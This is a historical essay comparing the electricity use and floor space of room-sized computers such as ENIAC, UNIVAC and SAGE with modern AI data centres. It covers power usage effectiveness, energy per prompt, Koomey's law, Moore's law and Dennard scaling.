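# The energy and space used by early computers and by large language models: a historical comparison

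## What is measured: power, energy, space and work done

Electronic computers use electricity to do arithmetic and turn nearly all of it into heat. The US War Department announced ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, in February 1946. It filled a large room and drew as much power as a small neighbourhood. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres, buildings full of computers. The biggest data centres draw as much power as a city. In the eighty years since ENIAC, the electricity needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of a trillion or more, while the total used by all computers has risen enormously. Whether computing now looks efficient or wasteful depends a good deal on what one measures.

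### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is a joule, and a thousand watts for an hour is a kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 million joules. A billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for the electricity use of countries and industries.

*A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik 1955), a catalogue for the US Army, listed ENIAC's power as 174 kilowatts. The energy it used also depends on how long it ran. In 1955 the operators tried to run the machine for 164 hours a week, which at 174 kilowatts comes to about 28,500 kWh. Only 113 of those hours were usable. Early computers drew much the same power whatever their workload, so the unusable hours used energy too, and the week's total comes to about 250 kWh per usable hour.

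Modern figures more often go wrong in the other direction, because people multiply a machine's rated power by the hours in a year. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, warn that the rating printed on a computer's power supply is generally two to three times what the computer typically draws. Data centres have the same problem. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that operators often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over time. What a news story might call a "one-gigawatt data centre" would use 8.8 TWh a year if it drew a full gigawatt throughout, but 5.3 TWh if its average draw were 60% of capacity (a load factor of 0.6).

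Estimates of the electricity used by the world's data centres vary with the method and with what is counted. For 2025, the IEA estimates 485 TWh and the research firm S&P Global about 788 TWh. Hannah Ritchie's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares the two. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it, whereas the IEA tries to estimate consumption more directly. S&P also counts cryptocurrency mining, probably 150 to 200 TWh, which would explain half to two-thirds of the gap between the two estimates.

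### Inside an AI data centre

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with a numerical version of the user's text by multiplying and adding. Training sets the parameters by adjusting them repeatedly on a vast body of writing. Inference runs the finished model to produce an answer. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use. Each multiplication or addition is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, or 100 trillion for a reply of 500 tokens. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for the research group Epoch AI, also gives about 100 trillion for a response, and about 10<sup>26</sup>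 for training a leading model. One training run therefore takes about as many operations as a trillion replies.

Companies do this work on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs that carry out many multiplications at once. They mount the chips in racks, cabinets the size of a large refrigerator. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households.

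Floor space can mean the footprint of the equipment, the hall with its aisles, the whole building with its cooling plant, or the land around it. Power density is power divided by floor area or by the number of racks. ENIAC used 174 kilowatts and occupied 1,800 square feet (167 square metres), so its power density was about one kilowatt per square metre.

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. Facility power adds cooling and the losses in converting and distributing electricity. The usual measure of that overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the energy a whole data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses over the same period. An industry group, The Green Grid, devised it, and the current international standard, from ISO (2026), specifies how to measure it but sets no target. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The ratio can also be calculated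 for early computers. EDVAC, which came after ENIAC, drew 50 kilowatts and its air conditioning another 25, according to Weik's survey, so its PUE was about 1.5. Google's data centres have a PUE of about 1.1.

A low PUE does not show that the computing is efficient. If engineers had halved EDVAC's own draw to 25 kilowatts and left the air conditioning alone, total power would have fallen by a third, but the PUE would have risen to 2. A PUE of 1.1 also does not mean that ten-elevenths of the electricity reaches the accelerators. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share of an AI data centre's power at less than half and attributes much of the rest to cooling. That can hold at some sites, since cooling takes from about 7% to over 30% of a data centre's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. At a PUE of 1.1, however, all overhead is only 9% of the total. Most of the electricity that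 does not reach the accelerators there must go to memory, ordinary processors and other parts of the servers, which count as IT equipment.

### One machine, one task, one facility, all machines

In 1946 ENIAC was at once a machine, a facility and a large part of the world's electronic computing. These are now three separate things, and a loose comparison can easily mismatch them, for example by comparing a single machine in 1946 with a whole facility today.

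Modern computing uses less or more power than ENIAC depending on what is counted. Koomey and colleagues put a 2009 laptop at 31 watts, less than 1/5,000 of ENIAC's power. The first phase of a Meta data centre, due in early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, or nearly 10,000 ENIACs. All machines together used 485 TWh in a year, an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 320,000 ENIACs running continuously. Around a third of that electricity, 155 TWh, went to data centres that specialise in AI.

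Energy can also be measured per task. ENIAC was used mainly to calculate the paths of shells. According to Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate a 60-second trajectory, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. At 174 kilowatts, that is 1,450 watt-hours per trajectory. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about 6,000 times less. Calculating a shell trajectory and answering a prompt are very different tasks, so the ratio reflects the difference in tasks as much as the difference in computers.

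The energy figure for a single task depends on what is counted. Elsworth and colleagues put the median Gemini prompt at 0.10 watt-hours when they used the narrower boundary common in earlier work, which mostly counts the active accelerators. The figure rose to 0.24 watt-hours when they added the host processors and memory, the idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges, and the data centre's overhead. Both figures leave out training, outside networks and the user's own device. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy spent developing the model. Multiplying Google's median by the number of prompts will not give a reliable total, because a small number of very long requests could account for most of the electricity.

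Google's team published water and carbon figures for the same prompt. Both are separate from electricity use. Carbon emissions depend on how the local grid generates its power, and water use depends on how a site cools its machines. Making the chips also takes energy. This comparison covers electricity and space, and includes water, carbon or manufacturing only where a source combines them with electricity.

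### The energy identity

A simple identity connects these scales:

**total energy = number of tasks × operations per task ÷ operations per joule × PUE**

Demand changes the number of tasks, algorithms change the operations per task, hardware changes the operations per joule, and building design changes the PUE. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet list similar factors but group hardware, software and model design as one kind of efficiency. They also include supply bottlenecks and government policy, which affect energy use through the other factors.

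ENIAC performed at most 5,000 additions a second, so a trajectory took at most 150,000 additions, at about 0.03 additions per joule. If a Gemini prompt takes 100 trillion operations, a guess good only to an order of magnitude, Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours implies about 130 billion operations per joule after allowing for PUE. On that estimate, operations per joule rose about four trillion-fold between the two, and operations per task rose nearly 700 million-fold. Most of the gain in efficiency went into doing more arithmetic per task, and the rest cut the energy per task 6,000-fold. At ENIAC's speed and efficiency, 100 trillion additions would take more than 600 years and use nearly a terawatt-hour.

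The terms are less independent than the formula suggests. Processing many users' prompts in a batch is a software technique, but it raises operations per joule by keeping the accelerators busy. Saving intermediate results lowers operations per task, because the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. A shift in what people ask for can also raise total energy, even if the number of requests stays the same. According to the IEA, generating video or having a model work through a long job as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text reply.

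### Doubling times

Researchers usually report gains in efficiency as a doubling time. If something doubles every *T* years, it grows each year by a factor of 2<sup>1/T</sup>. Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Since 2<sup>1/1.6</sup> is 1.54, efficiency grew by about 54% a year. Economists and engineers often use the continuous growth rate instead, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *T*, or 43% for the same trend. The two percentages describe the same progress and are easy to confuse.

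Small differences in doubling time make a large difference over a decade. Efficiency increases by a factor of 76 in ten years if it doubles every 1.6 years, but by a factor of 14 if it doubles every 2.6 years, the pace that Koomey and Masanet give for the period after 2000.

Koomey's law also describes computers at full load. Servers in typical business use came close to full load only 5 to 15% of the time, so the electricity used per useful task could change over time at a rather different rate.

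### What counts as an operation

Operations per joule has the longest historical record of any term in the identity, and it is the hardest to define. One addition on ENIAC combined two ten-digit decimal numbers and took 200 microseconds. Each accumulator, the unit that stored and added numbers, had ten rings of electronic switches, one per decimal place. A ring counted incoming pulses and sent a pulse to the next ring whenever it passed nine.

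Ten decimal digits carry about as much information as 33 binary digits, or bits. AI accelerators often multiply numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Such coarse arithmetic works for language models because each result is a sum of many products, but it would have been useless for a firing table. Short numbers need much smaller circuits and less energy, so a chip's operations per joule depend on the number format.

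Some of the mismatch favours ENIAC, which took 14 times as long to multiply as to add. Its numbers were also fixed-point, with the decimal point in a set place, so strictly speaking it performed no floating-point operations (FLOPs). A floating-point number includes its own scale, which takes extra circuitry to handle.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, points out that addition times are comparable only between numbers of the same length. He instead measured how fast machines could do a standard bundle of work, and changed the bundle as computers changed. For machines from around the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that raises the score for memory and lowers it for slow input and output. ENIAC scores very low because it could store only twenty numbers and read its data from punched cards. Koomey and colleagues adopted his scale and put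 ENIAC's power at 150 kilowatts, following a 1946 newspaper report. The table keeps their power figure and varies only the definition of an operation. Its second row uses a mix from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Nordhaus also describes.

| What counts as one operation on ENIAC | Operations per second | Operations per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit addition | 5,000 | 120,000 |
| Seven additions to one multiplication | 1,900 | 46,000 |
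| Ten-digit multiplication | 360 | 8,600 |
| "Computation" on Nordhaus's scale | 18 | 437 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 275 for the same machine. This difference matters less over a long period. A straight line from ENIAC's 437 to the laptop of 2009 gives a doubling time of 1.5 years. Starting from 120,000 instead, with the laptop's score unchanged, gives 1.9 years. Efficiency improves enormously either way, but extending the two lines by a few decades gives quite different projections.

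Extending the line to AI accelerators is harder. Three of the computers that Koomey and colleagues measured had powerful graphics processors, the forerunners of today's AI chips. The team included the electricity those processors used but did not count their computation, because it was unclear how to measure it on Nordhaus's scale. Modern accelerators are rated in FLOP per second at a stated number format, so anyone drawing a single curve from 1946 to the present has to switch units at some point and choose a conversion factor.

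## Room-sized computers, 1945 to the early 1960s

Differences in units are less of a problem in the first fifteen years of that curve. ENIAC, the first UNIVAC and IBM's early transistor computers for business all added decimal numbers of ten or eleven digits, so their speeds can be compared fairly directly. Their power use and floor space are harder to determine, because manufacturers, users and later writers often counted different equipment.

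### ENIAC and its tubes

John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built ENIAC with a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School in Philadelphia between 1943 and 1945. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Brief History of the ENIAC Computer*, the machine weighed 30 tons and filled a 1,500-square-foot room, with about 18,000 vacuum tubes in 40 nine-foot-high cabinets. The Army moved it to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in 1947. Weik's 1955 survey gives figures for the machine at Aberdeen, where it occupied a larger area of 1,800 square feet and had 42 cabinets and 17,468 tubes.

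The lowest published figure for ENIAC's power use is 150 kilowatts, which Koomey's team used and Wikipedia also gives. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics (2021) gives 160, and Weik gives 174. Power use may have actually grown between some of these figures, since the Army kept adding equipment, including a small magnetic memory in 1953. The calculations here use 174 kilowatts. Using 150 would make each result 14% lower.

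Most of this power went into keeping the tubes working. A vacuum tube is an airless glass bulb. A heater inside it warms a metal surface until it gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a wire grid controls how many of them cross to the other side. The heater needs current whether or not the tube is switching, so an idle tube computer drew nearly as much power as a busy one. In the 6SN7, a common double tube of the 1940s, the heater alone took almost 4 watts. ENIAC used about 10 watts per tube, including the current through the tubes, the power supplies and everything else. Switching the machine off between jobs would have saved electricity, but heating and cooling strained the tubes and broke some of them.

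ENIAC's accumulators needed 28 tubes to hold and count each decimal digit, according to *ENIAC Turns 75* (Communications of the ACM, 2021). At 10 watts a tube, each digit used 280 watts.

Two 20-horsepower blowers pushed outside air through the cabinets to remove the heat, but the room still reached 50°C, according to Data Center Dynamics.

### The energy of one addition

ENIAC drew 174 kilowatts. An addition took 200 microseconds and used about 35 joules, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for a third of a second. The machine could do 357 ten-digit multiplications a second, each of which took 2,800 microseconds and used about 490 joules, enough to run the same bulb for five seconds.

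The usual rate of 5,000 additions a second assumes that ENIAC did one addition at a time. As first built, it could do several at once because its 20 accumulators worked in parallel. Communications of the ACM gives a peak of 50,000 additions a second. At that rate, one addition would take 3.5 joules, and the gain in operations per joule from ENIAC to a Gemini prompt would be about 400 billion-fold instead of four trillion-fold. In 1948 the Army converted ENIAC to run stored programs, which cut the setup time for a new problem from days to hours. Weik lists its operation in 1955 as sequential, so 5,000 additions a second is the better figure for its later years.

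People and punched cards usually limited how fast ENIAC's work got done. Thomas Haigh, a historian who co-wrote *ENIAC in Action*, told Communications of the ACM that the machine finished its calculations very quickly and then mostly sat idle until someone did something. ENIAC took about half a second to read one card, which held eight ten-digit numbers. In that time it used enough energy for 2,400 additions.

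ENIAC wasted more energy when it broke down. Its first tubes were ordinary radio tubes, and one burned out almost every day until better ones became available in 1948. Finding the dead tube took hours at first, but the team eventually cut this to about 15 minutes. Even in 1955, ENIAC ran for an average of only 5.6 hours between errors. The Army shut it down on 2 October that year. At the 164 hours a week that the operators attempted in 1955, it would have used about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours in a full year.

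### Did ENIAC dim the lights of Philadelphia?

A popular but disputed story says that the lights of Philadelphia dimmed whenever someone switched ENIAC on. Data Center Dynamics says the machine caused blackouts in the city. Wikipedia calls the dimming a rumor. MLH (2014), an organisation that runs programming events for students, calls it an urban legend and says Eckert unequivocally denied it.

Haigh, who wrote *ENIAC in Action* with Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope, complained at the machine's seventieth anniversary that most popular accounts of computer history misrepresent how technology progresses and leave out many of the people responsible (The Pennsylvania Gazette, 2016). His criticism is a reason to be wary of colourful stories about ENIAC, but it does not show whether this one is true.

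ENIAC's load was very likely too small to cause blackouts in Philadelphia. US utilities generated about 223 TWh in 1946, an average of roughly 180 watts per American. Philadelphia had about two million people, so at the national average the city used some 360 megawatts. ENIAC would have added one part in 2,000 to that load. A streetcar of a type then running in Philadelphia, with four 55-horsepower motors, could draw about as much power when it pulled away from a stop.

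The lights inside the Moore School could have dimmed, however. Cold tube heaters briefly draw several times their normal current, and a surge like that on one building's wiring can dim its lamps. Perhaps the story began there and was later exaggerated, but that is a guess.

### Tube computers as products

Eckert and Mauchly then designed UNIVAC I, which Remington Rand sold to government agencies and large companies from 1951. It had 5,400 tubes and stored numbers as sound pulses travelling through mercury. Weik's 1955 survey gives its area as 1,000 square feet and its power as 124.5 kilovolt-amperes (kVA). A kVA figure is voltage multiplied by current, and for most equipment it is equal to or somewhat higher than the power in kilowatts. UNIVAC I drew about 70% of ENIAC's power with 31% as many tubes, partly because it also contained 18,000 crystal diodes and ten tape drives.

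Getting rid of the heat was difficult. In the summer of 1952, high temperatures interrupted the operation of two UNIVACs at the factory in Philadelphia. The Census Bureau was about to install one of them in Maryland, and it asked the National Bureau of Standards to find out why. *Ventilating System for the Univac Computer* (McDorman and Achenbach, 1952) reports on tests of both machines and of a third at the Pentagon. According to the operators, each drew about 125 kilowatts. Blowers forced outside air up through the cabinets, where temperature switches cut the power at 135°F (57°C).

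The overheating had mostly ordinary causes. At the factory, hot air left the building about ten feet above the intake, so some of it went back into the computer and made the incoming air 7 to 10°F warmer than outside air. The Pentagon's intake was at ground level and collected leaves and paper. The cabinet sections with the most tubes heated the air up to three times as much as the coolest sections, so one hot section could stop the whole machine. The switches that shut the computer down also stopped its fans as a fire precaution, when it most needed air. McDorman and Achenbach recommended 30,000 cubic feet of air a minute, with the intake well away from the exhaust, and judged that this would cost less than refrigeration.

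Other customers did install refrigeration. Bank of America's IBM 702, a tube computer for business records, drew 93 kilowatts and occupied 2,500 square feet, according to the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), where Weik worked. The air conditioning took another 68 kilowatts. That would be a PUE of about 1.7, although the system also cooled offices. The bank's buildings had not been designed for computers, so the bank had to add false ceilings, partitions and air spaces.

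### SAGE

The largest computers of the period, in both power use and floor space, belonged to the US Air Force. SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of air-defence centres that collected radar reports, showed the aircraft on screens and helped staff direct weapons to intercept them. IBM built its AN/FSQ-7 computers and installed them in pairs. One did the work while the other stayed switched on as a spare, according to MITRE, a research organisation that grew out of the project.

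Estimates of SAGE's power use differ by a factor of four. In BRL's *Computing System Descriptions* (1961), part of a later edition of Weik's survey, IBM lists a pair of the computers at 750 kilowatts, 275 tons and 22,500 square feet (2,090 square metres), with another 35,000 square feet for the displays. In the same entry, System Development Corporation, which wrote SAGE's programs on a system in Santa Monica, California, reports 1,500 kilowatts for the computer and 288 for cooling. MITRE gives 3 megawatts for a site.

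The most commonly repeated figure, 3 megawatts, is probably too high for the computers alone. Tube computers in 1955 averaged about 110 tubes per kilowatt. At that ratio, the roughly 50,000 tubes IBM counted in a pair of computers would need about 450 kilowatts. MITRE counts 60,000 tubes in each computer, so a pair would need about 1,100 kilowatts. The remainder may have gone to displays, cooling and the rest of the building, or 3 megawatts may have been the capacity of the supply. Dr. Dobb's' *History of Computing #1* equates 3 megawatts with the use of 2,000 average American homes. In 1960, when an average household used less than half a kilowatt, it was closer to the use of 7,000 homes.

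An air-defence centre needed a spare computer because it could not stop for a burnt-out tube, though the spare used a lot of electricity and did no work most of the time. Google similarly keeps idle machines ready for surges in demand. Tube computers had also become far more dependable by 1960. The Santa Monica system worked for 97% of the hours its operators tried to use it in early 1960, against 69% for ENIAC in 1955.

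### What transistors changed

A transistor does the job of a vacuum tube in a small piece of semiconductor, with no heater and no vacuum. BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) gives about 6,000 transistors per kilowatt for a sample of transistor machines, or about a sixth of a watt of the computer's total power per transistor. The equivalent figure for tube machines was about 9 watts per tube, more than 50 times as much.

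Transistors improved the power use of whole computers less than their speed, partly because designers used far more transistors than they had used tubes. The arithmetic unit of the IBM 7080, a large machine, had 36,000 transistors, twice the number of tubes in all of ENIAC. Tape drives, printers and card machines also still had motors, whose power use transistors did not reduce.

The table compares three tube systems with two transistor computers, the IBM 7070 and its faster successor, the 7074. BRL's *IBM 7070* (1961) and the entry that follows it give the power and speed of both transistor computers.

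| Computer | In use from | Switching parts | Power (kW) | Floor area (sq ft) | Additions per second | Joules per addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | Tubes | 174 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 35 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Tubes | 125 | 1,000 | 8,300 | 15 |
| IBM AN/FSQ-7 (pair) | 1957 | Tubes | 750 | 22,500 | 83,000 | 9 |
| IBM 7070 | 1960 | Transistors | 30 | 1,600 | 14,000 | 2.2 |
| IBM 7074 | 1961 | Transistors | 29 | Varied | 100,000 | 0.3 |

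The rows are not fully comparable. The times for the three IBM machines include fetching a number from memory, but the UNIVAC's does not, so the UNIVAC looks better than it should. The AN/FSQ-7 worked on two 16-bit numbers at a time, each holding only about as much information as five decimal digits. The 7070's power and area come from an Army supply agency in Brooklyn. IBM's figure for the 7070 was 19.3 kVA, while an Air Force base in South Carolina reported 39.8 kVA, so the choice of installation alone can change the result by a factor of two.

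From ENIAC to the 7074, power fell to a sixth and speed rose twentyfold, so the energy needed for an addition fell by a factor of about 120 in fifteen years, or by half every 2.2 years. This is slower than Koomey's law, partly because the performance measure behind that law also counts larger memories and faster input as gains.

Floor space hardly changed when transistors replaced tubes. The Brooklyn 7070 took up nearly as much room as ENIAC, and its air conditioning needed another 800 square feet, though Union Carbide fitted the same model into 864 square feet. BRL stopped looking for a consistent relation between a computer's size and any other factor after finding large installations in spaces from "a corner of a basement to an entire floor". Much of the area was taken up by tape drives, printers and the space to walk between them, which transistors did not reduce.

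Cooling did not always shrink with the computer. The Brooklyn agency's air conditioning drew 54 kilowatts for a 30-kilowatt machine, a PUE of 2.8, though some of the cooling capacity served another room.

Transistors let buyers choose a smaller computer or a faster one. The IBM 1401, a business computer, drew about 3 to 12 kilowatts depending on the model and the equipment attached, according to BRL's *IBM 1401* (1964). The UNIVAC LARC, a transistor computer for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, needed 350 kVA, about twice ENIAC's power, according to BRL's 1961 survey. IBM told customers for Stretch, its large scientific computer, to set aside at least 1,800 square feet for the computer, the same area as ENIAC.

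### How much electricity all of them used

In 1946, ENIAC used less than a thousandth of one percent of the electricity that American utilities generated. According to BRL, manufacturers had produced several thousand large computers by 1961 and had orders for thousands more. No one measured the total electricity these machines used, but the surveys allow a rough estimate.

Assuming 5,000 large computers were running, they would have used about 0.9 TWh a year if each drew 20 kilowatts, needed as much again for cooling and ran half the time. If each drew 30 kilowatts, with the same again for cooling, and ran continuously, the total would have been 2.6 TWh. The 23 SAGE systems then in operation add between 0.15 TWh, using IBM's figure of 750 kilowatts per pair of computers, and 0.6 TWh, using MITRE's figure of 3 megawatts per site. The combined total is between 1 and 3 TWh, or roughly 0.1 to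 0.4% of the approximately 760 TWh the United States generated in 1960.

That is a small share, but the electricity used by computers had risen roughly a thousandfold from ENIAC's 1.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, even though the energy needed for an addition had fallen about a hundredfold. Nearly all of the increase came from the growing number of machines, since a typical computer in 1961 drew much less power than ENIAC.

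Electricity also cost little next to the computers themselves. Remington Rand charged $16,200 a month for a basic UNIVAC used 40 hours a week. At 125 kilowatts, the machine would have used about 22,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Even at three cents per kilowatt-hour, a high price for a large customer, the electricity would have cost about $650, or 4% of the rent.

### What people expected

In a 1950s edition of its survey, BRL saw "a definite trend toward transistorization" and expected it to save space, weight and power. Transistors did save all three for a given amount of computing. In the 1961 edition, BRL warned that a computer drawing more than 50 kilowatts might have to be installed wherever in the building the electricity was available.

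Speed mattered far more to the people who designed and bought the machines. Weik opened his history of ENIAC with a passage, evidently from the inventors' patent, stating that no machine on the market could meet "the full demand of modern computational methods". According to the passage, the best existing machines had greatly shortened work that might have taken days or months by older methods, but this was still inadequate for many scientific problems. IBM likewise described its transistor-based 7090 as about six times faster than the tube-based 709, and said that engineers designing aircraft and rockets could now calculate in much more detail than before.

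## Smaller machines and the long rise in efficiency, 1960s to 2005

In the transistor computers of 1961, each transistor sat in its own small package, and inches or feet of wire joined it to the others. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. This saves energy as well as space. To send a signal, a circuit has to charge the wire and the transistor at the far end, and shorter wires and smaller transistors need less charge.

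Two small computers from Digital Equipment Corporation illustrate the gain in efficiency. The PDP-8 of 1965 used separate transistors and drew 780 watts, while the PDP-11/20 of 1971 used integrated circuits and drew 400 watts. On the performance scale that Koomey and colleagues took from Nordhaus, the PDP-11/20 was 43 times as fast, so it did about 85 times as much computing per kilowatt-hour.

### Moore's law

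In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the most economical number of components to put on a chip was doubling every year. Adding components spreads the cost of making the chip over more of them, but it also raises the odds that a defect will ruin the whole chip, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years.

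The industry kept close to that pace, partly because its engineers treated the law as a target. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Between those two chips, the count doubled about every two years.

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip. People often quote it as "computing performance doubles every 18 months", which was roughly true of personal computers, but Moore never said this. The law also doesn't cover how much power the components use. A Pentium 4 chip used about 55 watts, while a computer with as many transistors would have needed 7 megawatts at the 6,000 transistors per kilowatt of BRL's 1961 sample.

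### Why smaller transistors did not melt the chip

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described the main reason for the rise in efficiency. Their rule, Dennard scaling, gives the conditions under which a chip can hold more transistors without getting hotter. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without it, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

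The rule applies to the MOS transistor, in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, acts through a thin insulating layer to turn a current on or off. In the chips that came to dominate computing, most of the power went into switching these transistors:

**switching power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Capacitance is the charge a circuit holds for each volt. Each time the circuit charges, it takes charge equal to its capacitance times the voltage. The power supply delivers that charge at the same voltage, so the energy supplied is capacitance times voltage squared. Multiplying that energy by the number of times the circuit charges each second gives the power.

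Now divide every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, by the same factor *k*:

1. The length and width each shrink by *k*, so the area shrinks by *k*².
2. Capacitance is proportional to the area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area shrinks by *k*² and the thickness by *k*, so capacitance falls by *k*.
3. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. Electrons move at the same speed as before but have a shorter way to go, and the transistor can switch *k* times as often.
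4. Power therefore changes by 1/*k* (capacitance) × 1/*k*² (voltage squared) × *k* (frequency), which comes to 1/*k*².

Power and area both fall by *k*², so the power per unit of area stays constant.

If *k* is 1.4, each transistor takes up half the area. A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and uses no more power. It can therefore do 2.8 times as many operations per joule.

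The voltage has to fall for this to work. If it stayed the same while everything else followed the rule, each transistor would use as much power as before in half the area, so the chip would produce twice as much heat per square millimetre. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) describes the rule as scaling voltages down along with dimensions.

In practice, chipmakers followed the rule loosely. Most logic chips ran on 5 volts from the 1970s until about 1990 because customers wanted new chips to work with old ones. Processors became hotter. The processor in the first IBM PC used a watt or two, while the hottest PC processors of 2004 used more than 100 watts. Around that time voltages almost stopped falling, which ended Dennard scaling.

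### Koomey's measurements

Dennard's rule concerns a single transistor, but a computer also has a power supply, disks and fans. To find out how much the efficiency of whole computers had improved, Koomey's team divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. They did this for 76 computers, from ENIAC to the desktops and laptops of 2009.

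The performance figures came from Nordhaus, an economist who had rated more than 200 computers to study how fast computing was becoming cheaper. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. Koomey's team took the power figures for early machines from Weik's surveys and those for later machines mostly from measurements. They tested some old PCs at Microsoft's computer archive and, according to Koomey's 2010 slides, others in his in-laws' basement.

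They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would be a perfect fit. The last column converts the study's 95% confidence intervals into doubling times.

| Period | Computers | R² | Doubling time (years) | 95% range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1946–2009 | 76 | 0.983 | 1.57 | 1.5–1.6 |
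| Mainly tubes, 1946–1958 | 10 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 0.9–2.4 |
| Tubes to transistors, 1958–1963 | 19 | 0.21 | 1.18 | 0.6–460 |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 0.96 | 1.55 | 1.1–2.5 |
| PCs only, 1981–2009 | 31 | 0.96 | 1.49 | 1.4–1.6 |

The team published the work in a history journal in 2011, and MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) called the trend "Koomey's law". Koomey told the magazine that efficiency was already doubling every 18 months before transistors, so the trend did not come from chips alone. Tube designers who wanted more speed also used smaller parts with less capacitance and lower currents, which saved power.

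The long-run trend is solid, but the differences between periods are much less certain. Ten tube computers are too few to show that efficiency improved faster in the 1950s than later, because the range for that period easily includes 1.57 years. The line is almost no use for 1958 to 1963, because computers on sale at the same time differed so much in efficiency. IBM's Stretch did 145 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as its small 1620, which came out a year earlier.

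The study has the least data for the years when integrated circuits took over. It includes only five machines from between 1963 and 1981: a large business computer, the two small DEC computers described above, a supercomputer and the first IBM PC. It includes none of the IBM System/360 or 370 mainframes that filled corporate computer rooms in those years.

R² also makes the fit look tighter than it is. Efficiency rose more than a trillionfold over six decades, and almost any steady trend that long will have an R² close to 1. A typical computer's efficiency differs from the trend line by a factor of about 3.4. That hardly matters over sixty years, but it equals nearly three years of progress, so comparing any two machines built a few years apart can give a badly wrong doubling time.

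Nordhaus's scale combined several benchmarks and did not cover every computer. Koomey and colleagues estimated each missing score from that of a similar machine, usually by comparing theoretical ratings. They could check this method against tests with real programs for six computers, and the estimates were between 8% too low and 20% too high. Some power figures were also estimates. For some PCs of about 2001, the team had only the power at idle and added 20 watts, but the errors in both kinds of estimate are small compared with a trillionfold rise.

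The study measured computers only at full load, which they seldom reach, and left out screens and cooling. These limits matter more for estimating electricity bills.

Koomey's team expected the improvement to continue for at least another five to ten years, but it had already slowed. The physicist Richard Feynman had calculated in 1985 that computers could in theory become 100 billion times more efficient, and by 2009 they had improved by a factor of about 40,000. At the earlier pace, they would have reached Feynman's limit in about 2042.

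### From the room to the desk and the pocket

For ordinary users, most of the early gains went into smaller machines. IBM's 7090, a large transistor computer of 1959, drew 28 kilowatts. The IBM PC of 1981 was nearly four times as fast on Nordhaus's scale and drew 72 watts without its screen.

Once computers fit on a desk, their power use more or less stopped falling. A 2009 Dell office desktop drew 74 watts, almost the same as the first IBM PC of 1981, and was about 74,000 times as fast. Nearly all the gain in efficiency went into speed. By 2009, an office computer as fast as the 1981 PC could have run on a fraction of a watt, but hardly anyone wanted one that slow.

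Machines that ran on batteries had to use less power. Laptops used a third to a fifth as much as comparable desktops. A typical mobile phone of 2005 had a battery of 3 or 4 watt-hours, so a phone that lasted two days on a charge averaged less than a tenth of a watt. Koomey's examples of devices made possible by efficient chips include a solar-powered street bin that compacts its rubbish and sends a text message when it is full.

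### The largest machines

The power drawn by the fastest computers fell at first and then rose. Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory that bought the 350-kVA UNIVAC LARC, was also the first customer for the CDC 6600 in 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 CPU cabinet (2 of 4)*. The 6600 was about three times as fast as Stretch, the previous record holder, and drew about 30 kilowatts, less than a third as much as Stretch. Its successor in the late 1960s, the CDC 7600, drew 95 kilowatts.

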